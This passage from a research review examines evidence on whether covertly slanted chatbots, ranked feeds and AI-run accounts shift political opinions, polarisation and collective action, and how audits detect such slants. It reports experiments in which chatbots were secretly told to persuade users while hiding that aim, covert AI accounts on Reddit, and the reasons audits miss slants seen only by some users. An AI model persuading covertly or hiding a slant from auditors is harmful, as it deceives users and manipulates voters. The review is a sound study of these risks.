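Having more conversations with hidden persuasion did not measurably increase the effect. To predict which users would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them, the researchers reran people's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction. The top third of users later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's opinions moved no further. This is only weak evidence that repetition adds nothing. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the bottom third would have moved by about 0.02 standard deviations and the top third by about 0.05, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

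A poorly designed instruction could also have produced these results, but a trial in the introductory weeks makes that less likely. The researchers gave some users' chatbots a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media for mental health, and gave the other users' chatbots a balanced instruction. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with them. Afterwards, the first group's opinions were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

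That instruction was more forceful because it told the chatbot to keep making the case until the subject changed. The trial is probably a better guide than the main experiment to what happens when a voter asks a slanted chatbot about a ballot proposal, since the voter has raised the subject.

### What users noticed

The chatbot's restraint did not completely hide its purpose. On a five-point scale, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction agreed more strongly than the control group that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points, and that it felt biased, by 0.12 points. A 0.13-point difference would result if about one person in eight moved up one step and nobody else changed. The group was also less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, by about 0.14 points each.

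They still sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted the service about as much. But they were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show whether unpaid customers would have left.

People who had the openly persuasive conversation were much more suspicious. Compared with the control group's ratings of a chat about autumn, they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade and 1.28 higher for bias. Velez and colleagues also took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention a basic income, and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A separate AI model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the chatbot's subtler reply higher in 67% of pairs. An operator whose chatbot argues harder should therefore expect more influence in each conversation, but also more suspicious and less satisfied users.

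Participants had some reason to be on guard because they were warned in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Ordinary customers get no such warning when the operator keeps the AI's slant secret.

### What the experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested one issue and one method, a mild instruction in the system prompt. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources, and the researchers think either might have larger effects. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. The payments and the economic prompts probably created more openings for influence than ordinary use would. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

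They also did not test the case in the catalogue entry, where the slant agrees with what people already think. Everyone who had an opinion got the opposite argument. A chatbot that argued for its users' views would probably arouse less suspicion, as Jakesch's writing assistant did among people who agreed with it. Someone could test that case with the same service by reversing the instruction and measuring how people reacted to contrary evidence or whether they acted on their views.

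### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about politics range from 8% of adults to more than 40%, largely because surveys ask different questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults that asked specifically about that year's elections. About half of American adults use chatbots, so roughly one chatbot user in six used them for election information. In February, 13% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots to get news.

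The highest figure comes from a vaguer question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. Many people who use a chatbot to look up a politician once a year would be in that 44% but not in Van Green's 8%. Even so, 63% of Verasight's respondents said they would not be comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

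Undecided voters seem harder to reach through chatbots than committed ones. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That included 15% of those planning to vote for Democrats and 17% of those planning to vote for Republicans, but only 9% of undecided voters, who were also less likely to look for information from any source. Age made a bigger difference, with 21% of voters under 35 likely to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65.

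For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including those in which people were trying to use government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, people asked whom or what to vote for.

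*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses other data from Anthropic, found that about half a percent of American conversations in April and May were about politics. This figure is much lower than 5.75% because it counts only conversations mainly about politics and public records. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one would be

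$$1 - (1 - 0.0051)^{80} \approx 0.34.$$

The true share of users is probably well below a third, because people who care about politics have most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that these people's opinions also tend to be the hardest to change.

Averages over a week or a month also hide how much interest rises near a vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Primary elections have a smaller effect. In states that held one in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with other states. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity reached just over 1% of total usage before the 2024 presidential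 election. That figure covers several weeks and all of Anthropic's products, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2026 figures.

Most people who discussed the 2026 elections with Claude wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that when people asked about less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote.

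A slant could matter more there than the low averages suggest. Voters know little about such contests and often have no party line to follow. Chatbots also have little reporting on them to draw on, which is how websites posing as local newspapers got into ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asks on Election Day votes within hours, so the influence has little time to fade. These figures cover only Claude, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

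### Feeds, search results and AI-run accounts

Social media users see political posts without asking for them. The platforms use machine learning to predict what will hold each user's attention and rank posts accordingly. A ranking system that favours one side's posts is therefore a biased AI system, even though people wrote the posts.

Two experiments during the 2020 American election found no measurable effect of such ranking on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle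 and colleagues (2023) cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on any of eight kinds of attitude, including how extreme people's views were and what they thought of the candidates.

The second result is the field evidence most relevant to the catalogue entry's concern about congruent bias, and it counts against that concern. But both experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. If the feeds had already changed their opinions or the accounts they followed, three months of a different feed might not have reversed those changes.

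An experiment on Elon Musk's social network X supports this explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

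The ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the ranking off. It did not change which party they identified with. This is good evidence that a slanted AI system in ordinary use can move political opinions, at least among active users of one platform.

Researchers outside the company can also re-rank X's feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with a browser extension that used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. Moving those posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people over ten days changed participants' warmth towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

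Web searches can also bring AI text to people who wouldn't choose to consult a chatbot. In the May survey behind *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 62% of registered voters said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who said they would rely on chatbots. Google shows AI-written summaries above some of its results, though it is unclear how many political searches produce one. NPR's test, described earlier, found that these summaries were worse than chatbots at challenging foreign falsehoods. Searchers raise the subject themselves, which removes the main obstacle in Velez and colleagues' experiment. But a summary of a few sentences leaves as little room for argument as the chatbot's brief remarks did in that study.

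Someone who controls no platform can instead use AI to run social media accounts that pass for people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly did this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI accounts succeeded three to six times as often as people did. The researchers decided not to publish it after the forum's moderators objected to the secrecy. People who post opinions there have asked for counterarguments and publicly credit those who change their minds, so the success rate is weak evidence of how persuasive AI accounts would be when they interrupt conversations elsewhere.

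*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of large groups of AI accounts that coordinate and adapt to the communities they join. They could make an opinion look more popular than it is, which might sway people who want to fit in with their group. The paper predicts these effects but does not measure them, and the accounts would still need an audience.

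In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter (now X) during the 2016 American election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the accounts' posts. Most exposures were among strong Republicans, whose politics the campaign largely matched. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI makes such accounts cheaper to run and more convincing, but they still have to attract followers.

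### An estimate for a whole electorate

Reach and effect can be combined into a rough estimate of how many votes a slanted chatbot could change. Suppose its operator secretly argues for a ballot proposal like the $1,500 basic income for eight weeks. Let $r$ be the share of voters who use the chatbot regularly, $s$ the share of those users who don't already support the proposal, and $e$ the effect on those people's votes. The shift in the result is

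$$\Delta = r \times s \times e$$

About half of American adults use chatbots. If half of them use this one about as much as the participants in the basic income experiment did, and voters are like other adults, then $r$ is 25%. If opinion starts out evenly divided, $s$ is 50%. Velez and colleagues estimate $e$ at 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The shift would be $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 1$, or about 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.46.

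| Share of voters who use the chatbot regularly | Estimated shift, in percentage points | 95% interval from the uncertainty in $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.13 | −0.20 to 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.40 to 0.93 |

The negative values reflect statistical noise, since the chatbot is unlikely to have driven people away from its side. The estimate of 1 point may be somewhat low. Scaling the open conversation's 21 points by the ratio of the two effects on opinion ($21 \times 0.034/0.36$) gives about 2 points, which would double every estimate in the table. The most likely shift at 25% reach is therefore between an eighth and a quarter of a percentage point.

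The term $s$ is smaller when a slant fits what the population already believes. If 80% of users already supported the proposal, $s$ would be 20% and the estimated shift would fall to 0.05 points. Such a slant could still win votes by getting supporters to turn out or keeping them from changing their minds, but the estimate leaves those effects out because no one in the experiment used a chatbot that argued for their own side.

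Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. Few people have ten conversations a week without being paid, and opinions on a basic income are easier to change than opinions on most issues people vote on. The estimate could also be too low, because an operator could argue more forcefully, continue for longer than eight weeks, or slant the AI's answers to people who ask about the proposal on their own.

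Chatbot users may also pass on what they learn. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, describes research begun in the 1950s by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld. They argued that the media influence most people indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who follow the news and discuss it with others in their group. People who talk politics with a chatbot may well be opinion leaders, in which case the chatbot's slant could reach voters who never use one. But the same research finds that friends and family shape people's opinions more than the media do, which is also a reason to expect a chatbot's direct influence to be small.

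### Close elections and rival persuaders

A shift of 0.13 points changes the gap between the sides by about 0.25 points, because each converted voter leaves one side and joins the other. That would be about 2,500 votes in an election with a million voters. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million, or roughly 0.2 points, so an effect of this size could in principle decide a close election. Velez and colleagues accept that small effects could matter in such cases.

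That would be harder than the arithmetic implies. Voters have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about a basic income, so the effect would probably be smaller. An operator also can't know months ahead which contests will be that close, so it would have to slant answers about many of them, which gives outsiders more chances to notice. A local ballot measure or judicial race is an easier target, because voters have weaker opinions about it and more often ask a chatbot for help deciding.

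Rival chatbots with the opposite bias would cancel some of the effect. If 30% of voters use a chatbot that favours the proposal and another 20% use one that opposes it, then under the same assumptions the shifts are 0.15 points for and 0.10 points against, a net shift of 0.05 points in favour. Opposing sides already compete this way in national elections, where both spend heavily on advertising.

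Opposing influences cancel out only if they address the same subject and reach audiences of similar size. That is less likely for an obscure ballot measure or a policy that only one company cares about. Different companies' chatbots may also lean the same way, as most models in the questionnaire studies did, and then their effects would add up. Even when opposing slants leave vote totals unchanged, they may move the two sides' supporters further apart.

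## From individual opinions to social division and mass behaviour

According to the catalogue entry, a biased AI system that influenced many people could deepen social divisions or lead to disruptions as large as a city-wide blackout.

The evidence on whether chatbots divide people is mixed. Chatbots that agree with people can harden their opinions, but some chatbots have made people warmer towards the opposing party, at least briefly. On mass behaviour, chatbots can get people to sign petitions, especially people who already support the cause. The blackout comes from a simulation that did not include an AI system.

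### Two kinds of division

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy, while affective polarisation is dislike of the other side. Researchers often measure the latter by asking people to rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the other party's rating from their own party's.

Two groups' opinions can move apart while the average opinion stays the same. The average can also change without the groups moving apart, as when a biased chatbot raises everyone's score on an opinion scale by 5 points. Even when the groups' opinions do move apart, the groups may not like each other any less.

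### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. To allow for seasonal patterns, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. The data covered about 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

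The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in Congress. "Gun violence", for example, is more common in Democrats' speeches and "illegal immigrants" in Republicans'. After the launch, comments by liberals moved 0.003 further left and comments by conservatives about 0.003 further right. Scores cluster so closely around zero that this shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, they say. The language also became slightly more civil. A measure of toxic language fell by about 0.002, or roughly 1%, from an average of 0.173.

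The ideological result may come from how the researchers classified people. They counted someone as liberal or conservative based on the person's average score from June to November 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Suppose a moderate who usually scores 0 happens to average −0.02 over those months, so the study counts her as liberal. By winter she is back at 0, a change of +0.02. A year later she scores 0 both before and after ChatGPT's launch, so her score does not change. Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.02, and ChatGPT appears to have made her more liberal. The same error would make some other moderates look more conservative.

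Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It should be strongest among people who post rarely, because an average of a few comments is unreliable, and the study did find the largest shifts among less active users. Wang and colleagues attribute these larger shifts to the users relying more on ChatGPT. The users' comments became longer and more like AI text after the launch. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false launch date six months before the real one, less active users shifted in the opposite direction, so something other than ChatGPT can also move these scores.

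The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they labelled a comment "LLM-assisted" if a detector ranked it among the 30% least likely to be human. This method would label 30% of comments as LLM-assisted even if nobody had used AI. On average, the detector also gave comments only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed.

Comments labelled LLM-assisted leaned towards the view of whatever they were answering. Wang and colleagues see this as sycophancy that reinforces opinions among allies and softens disagreement between opponents. However, the scores depend on phrases, so a reply that repeats "illegal immigrants" to object to the term can also look conservative.

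The decline in toxic language is less open to these objections, since the researchers didn't sort people by how toxic they had been. Comments that the detector classed as human also became less toxic, so the researchers suggest that polite AI text may have changed the tone of the forum. But the months before the launch included a midterm election campaign, and people may have calmed down after the vote. Either way, politer comments don't prove that people disliked the other party less. Wang and colleagues accept that they measured people's posts, not their beliefs or feelings.

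### Chatbots that break partisan expectations

Experiments can measure those feelings directly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to each choose a political issue, write down their opinion and discuss it with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot claimed to support either the person's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the person. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and its opinion separately, which is hard to do with human conversation partners because someone's party usually predicts their opinions.

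People expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree. Chatbots that broke either expectation left people less polarised than a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, but they did so in different ways:

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between own and other party | Main reason | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 points smaller | People felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party | 9.6 points smaller |
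| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 points smaller | People felt 2.3 points cooler towards their own party | 4.6 points smaller |

People's own positions on the issue did not become measurably more extreme or more moderate. An AI system can therefore affect how divided people feel without changing their minds about policy. In the second result, polarisation fell mainly because people became less fond of their own party, so less polarisation does not always mean more goodwill.

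An other-party chatbot that disagreed with participants also reduced the warmth gap, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly understood which side the chatbot took. The chatbot's polite manner may explain some of the original effect. Among Republicans, only the other-party chatbot that agreed with them had a statistically significant effect.

The chatbot that shared both a person's party and opinion most closely matches the catalogue's case of a bias that fits the group. The experiment had no group without a partisan conversation, so part of the difference may be because this chatbot made people more polarised. People were also more satisfied with it than with any other version, and more willing to have similar discussions again.

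When the researchers surveyed people again at least a month later, nearly all the differences had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was 3.9 points further from their own position.

### How a chatbot portrays the other side

People often think their opponents are more extreme than they are. A chatbot can correct that mistake or make it worse, depending on how it portrays those opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five studies with 3,960 American partisans, using chatbots told to answer like a typical member of the other party.

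The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly buying, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Democratic chatbot scored 4.58. But Democrats' guesses about Republicans were even less accurate than the chatbot, so talking with it improved them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were more accurate to begin with and improved less. Across both parties, ten minutes of conversation raised warmth towards the other party by 4.3 points out of 100.

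That study had no control group, but a randomised experiment with 679 Democrats supports its result. Those who talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with about 17 for those who argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs or played a video game. In a repeat with new participants, most of the effect had faded after a week.

Another of the studies measured behaviour by having people choose between talking with a real member of the other party and thinking about their own death, each for three minutes. Of those who had first talked with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had first had a chat about cats and dogs.

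A biased portrait can therefore reduce hostility if it is less extreme than the one people already have. A more extreme portrait should be able to increase hostility, but neither Lira Luttges and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a chatbot that played a hostile or dishonest opponent. Someone trying to divide people would be more likely to build that kind of chatbot.

Fitting an AI system to people's existing views doesn't always divide them either. In the decision experiment described earlier, an ordinary sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann found at least weak evidence of this narrowing in 10 of their 30 tasks and of widening in only one.

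### When AI edits what people say to each other

AI systems also rewrite and explain the posts through which people influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's posts on 13 contested topics or draft new ones from their arguments. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, but the models still introduced a slant. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, for example, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism.

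A small change to each post could grow as people read each other's edited posts and then write new ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a model of this process. Let $x_i(t)$ be person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). If everyone is equally stubborn, the next opinion is

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\,[\,m\,x_j(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\,]$$

The stubbornness $\lambda$ is the weight people give their original opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ listens to person $j$. The expression in square brackets is $j$'s opinion as it appears after the AI edit. The edit pulls it towards the AI system's position, $\nu$, more strongly when $m$ is smaller.

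If the opinions start with an average of $\bar x(0)$, editing everyone's posts once changes the average expressed opinion by $(1-m)(\nu-\bar x(0))$. When influence in the network is evenly balanced, so that nobody has more total influence than anyone else, the long-run shift in the average is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)(\nu-\bar x(0))$$

If $\lambda = 0.3$, $m = 0.9$, the average opinion is 50 and an AI system pulls opinions towards 80, then one round of editing moves the average expressed opinion by 3 points. In the long run, people's actual opinions move by 5.7 points, 1.9 times as much.

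In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. Under the formula, this multiple can't exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.1 or less. People would then give their original opinion at most about a tenth of the weight and take the rest from posts they read. That is plausible for a new subject but much less so for abortion, the topic of that simulation.

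The formula describes the average, but the same model can also show what happens to the distance between groups. Suppose one group starts at 30 and another at 70, and members listen only to their own group. With the same values of $\lambda$ and $m$, they end up here:

| AI system that edits the posts | First group | Second group | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| One shared system that pulls towards 80 | 39.5 | 71.9 | 32.4 |
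| Separate systems that pull towards 10 and 90 | 26.2 | 73.8 | 47.6 |

A shared slant moves both groups in the same direction and closer together, while separate slants drive them apart. How users split between rival chatbots therefore matters more for division than the size of any one system's slant. Both results depend on readers taking an edited post as the writer's real opinion and on writers accepting every edit. Real writers can reject a version that overstates their view, and LinkedIn has withdrawn its tool for improving posts after offering it for more than two years.

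AI can also influence how readers understand a post. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues copied the feature's published instructions and tested Grok on 78 posts about abortion. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most of the claims supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed one instruction that mentioned "challenging mainstream narratives", the slant was no longer statistically significant.

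### From opinions to actions

Mass disruption requires people to act, while social division does not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions on causes such as electoral reform and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on another website and agreeing to receive the organisation's emails. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

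The strategies that changed people's opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Other strategies included asking people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them through a series of small commitments. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

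The researchers found no correlation between the two kinds of effect. Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between its effects on support for a petition and on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These tests are weak because they compare so few versions and strategies. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The tests also compare chatbots rather than people, so they don't show that the people who signed had kept their old opinions.

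The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. Someone who has long cared about child poverty needs only a reason to act today. This result is the best evidence so far that influence can be easier when it fits people's existing beliefs. A study that measured only opinions could therefore miss much of the effect of a slant that matches those beliefs.

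This analysis was exploratory, although the researchers checked that the result was not due to supporters' attitudes having no room to rise. They also paid people for their attention, and signing a petition takes only a minute or two. The effect may fade, as it did in the donation test.

Getting supporters to sign a petition is ordinary politics if they know that someone is trying to persuade them. The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to hide that aim, which is manipulation if concealing the purpose is enough to make persuasion manipulative. Operators on opposing sides could use the same method to make both sides more active without changing anyone's opinion.

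### The blackout study

Raman and colleagues studied whether false messages could black out a city without anyone hacking the power grid. They showed 5,124 people a fake notice of an electricity discount and asked how likely they were to change when they used power and to forward the notice to friends. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the notice would spread through networks of a million people, then estimated how the resulting change in demand would affect a simulated London grid.

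They used two standard models of how influence spreads. In the independent cascade model, each message has a separate chance of persuading the person who receives it. If that chance is $p$, someone who receives the message $n$ times acts on it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the probability is 20% after one message and about 49% after three. In the linear threshold model, each person acts only after receiving the message from a certain number of friends. A person with a threshold of three ignores the first two messages and acts on the third. The researchers adapted both models so that people could act on a message without forwarding it, or forward it without acting.

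The best-known figures come from a 2019 preprint. When the study appeared in the journal *PLoS ONE* in 2020, they were slightly lower:

| Version | People who comply | Residents who lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 11% to 30% | 7.3% to 100% |
| Published article | 9.4% to 26.8% | 5.6% to 100% |

In the preprint by Raman and colleagues, people could keep forwarding the message for several rounds. The published version allowed only one round, because an analysis of a billion cases of online sharing had found that most posts stop spreading immediately or after a single step. It also adjusted for people exaggerating what they would do. Someone who rated their likelihood of acting at 5 out of 10 was assumed to act 50% of the time in the preprint, but only 12.5% of the time in the most cautious version of the published study.

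A minority of households can cause a blackout because a power line has limited capacity. Suppose a line can carry 10% more than its usual peak load. If a message led 8% of households to double their use at the peak, the load would rise by 8% and the line would keep working. If 12% did so, the line would shut down and every household on it would lose power, including the 88% that had ignored the message. The same extra use spread over a whole day might do no harm. In an election, by contrast, each extra vote counts the same, and persuading a few more people usually changes little. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* raises a similar concern about roads, which also have limited capacity.

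The size of the blackout therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity the grid has. In one simulation where 17% of people complied, 35.4% of residents lost power when each line could carry 10% more than its usual peak. That fell to 5.9% with 15% spare capacity and 1.4% with 20%. The upper end of the published range, a total blackout, also assumes a heavily loaded grid.

The study's other assumptions are hard to check. It relied on what people said they would do, and nobody knows the right way to convert those answers into behaviour. Maps of London's local power lines are not public, so the researchers drew their own by assuming the lines follow the roads. They treated every building as a household and left out any emergency response by the power company. The simulation shows that such a blackout is conceivable but gives little idea of how likely one is.

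The study offers even less support for the catalogue entry's claim about biased AI. It did not involve AI, and its notice offered a discount, which people of any politics might want. The notice did not favour one side of any question or appeal to a group's beliefs.

Timing is a further obstacle for a slanted chatbot, because thousands of people have to act within the same few hours to overload a grid. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to wait for a suitable moment with each user. Remarks that reach people on different days might slowly change opinions, but they are a poor way to make a crowd act at once. An app that sends the same alert to millions of phones would be a more realistic danger, whether or not its users share any beliefs.

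## How slanted systems are detected and their influence limited

In most persuasion experiments, the researchers created the slant themselves and knew what to look for. Outsiders can examine only a chatbot's answers. Their audits can show that the answers are slanted or have changed, but they often test a version the public doesn't use, and they easily miss a slant that only some users see. Brief warnings make persuasive chatbots less influential, though the warnings may also make people resist accurate information. European and American rules each cover part of the problem, but neither deals well with a mild slant that nobody intended.

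### Asking the same questions repeatedly

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) explains that an audit puts controlled questions to a system many times and analyses the answers. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If an auditor asks once in June and once in July, chance could explain any difference. But if the chatbot takes one side in 12 of 100 answers in June and 31 of 100 in July, its behaviour has almost certainly changed.

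A change in a model's answers can come from the news rather than the model. To separate the two, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) included many questions whose answers shouldn't depend on campaign events. The study put 573 questions, in 22 versions each, to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some answers drifted gradually and others shifted suddenly. Announced updates explained some of the shifts, but others had no known cause.

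Many audits happen only once. The Forum AI test that Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 covered more than 3,100 questions, but it can't show how the same chatbots answered voters' questions in November. Nobody can go back later to collect answers to questions that weren't asked at the time.

Metaxa and Engler want continuous monitoring. Their system, AI Watchman, sends chatbots the same questions every week and records when they refuse to answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes the questions, which draw on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages about 421 topics. In September 2025, while Texas lawmakers were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more requests about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler accept that this timing doesn't prove OpenAI made a deliberate change. Refusals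 are easier to track than slant, because a program can count them without judging which side an answer favours.

### What tests through an API miss

Most auditors query models through an API rather than the consumer app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether API results match what ordinary users see in the app. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, half through the API and half in the chat interface. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants then graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

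GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so auditors can't correct their API results by a fixed amount. OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as a way to test how the chat models behave.

The API version of GPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 tests, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the version's name hadn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues used only 14 scenarios and did not measure political slant, so their results show that the two routes can differ but not how much they differ on politics.

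A larger comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), covered seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot interface. On a test of sycophancy about personal conflicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API, so an API audit would have made it look much less sycophantic than the product its customers used.

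The researchers tried to close the gap between the API and chat interface results by adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API tests. The average gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the API and the chat interface ran the same model, so they don't know what causes the gap.

A chatbot's web version and its API can also draw on different news sources. The Decoder describes a study in which two conservative German outlets, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13% of the references in ChatGPT's web version but only 2% through the API. Both belong to Axel Springer, which licenses its content to OpenAI. An audit run only through the API would have missed most of this preference.

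Testing a chatbot through its website takes more work than testing it through an API. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of chatbot memory, had to use the websites because the APIs don't include long-term memory. The researchers logged in to invented accounts by hand and passed the security checks, then let a program type the questions. A company's terms of service may forbid this kind of automation, even for research.

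### When only some users see the slant

Memory and other personal data make answers differ between users, as well as between the API and users' accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste identical questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a request for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the answers from users' accounts.

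A slant that affects only a few users is hard to find in an average. Suppose an auditor compares two sets of answers, such as those from before and after an update, and their slant ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $d$, the auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

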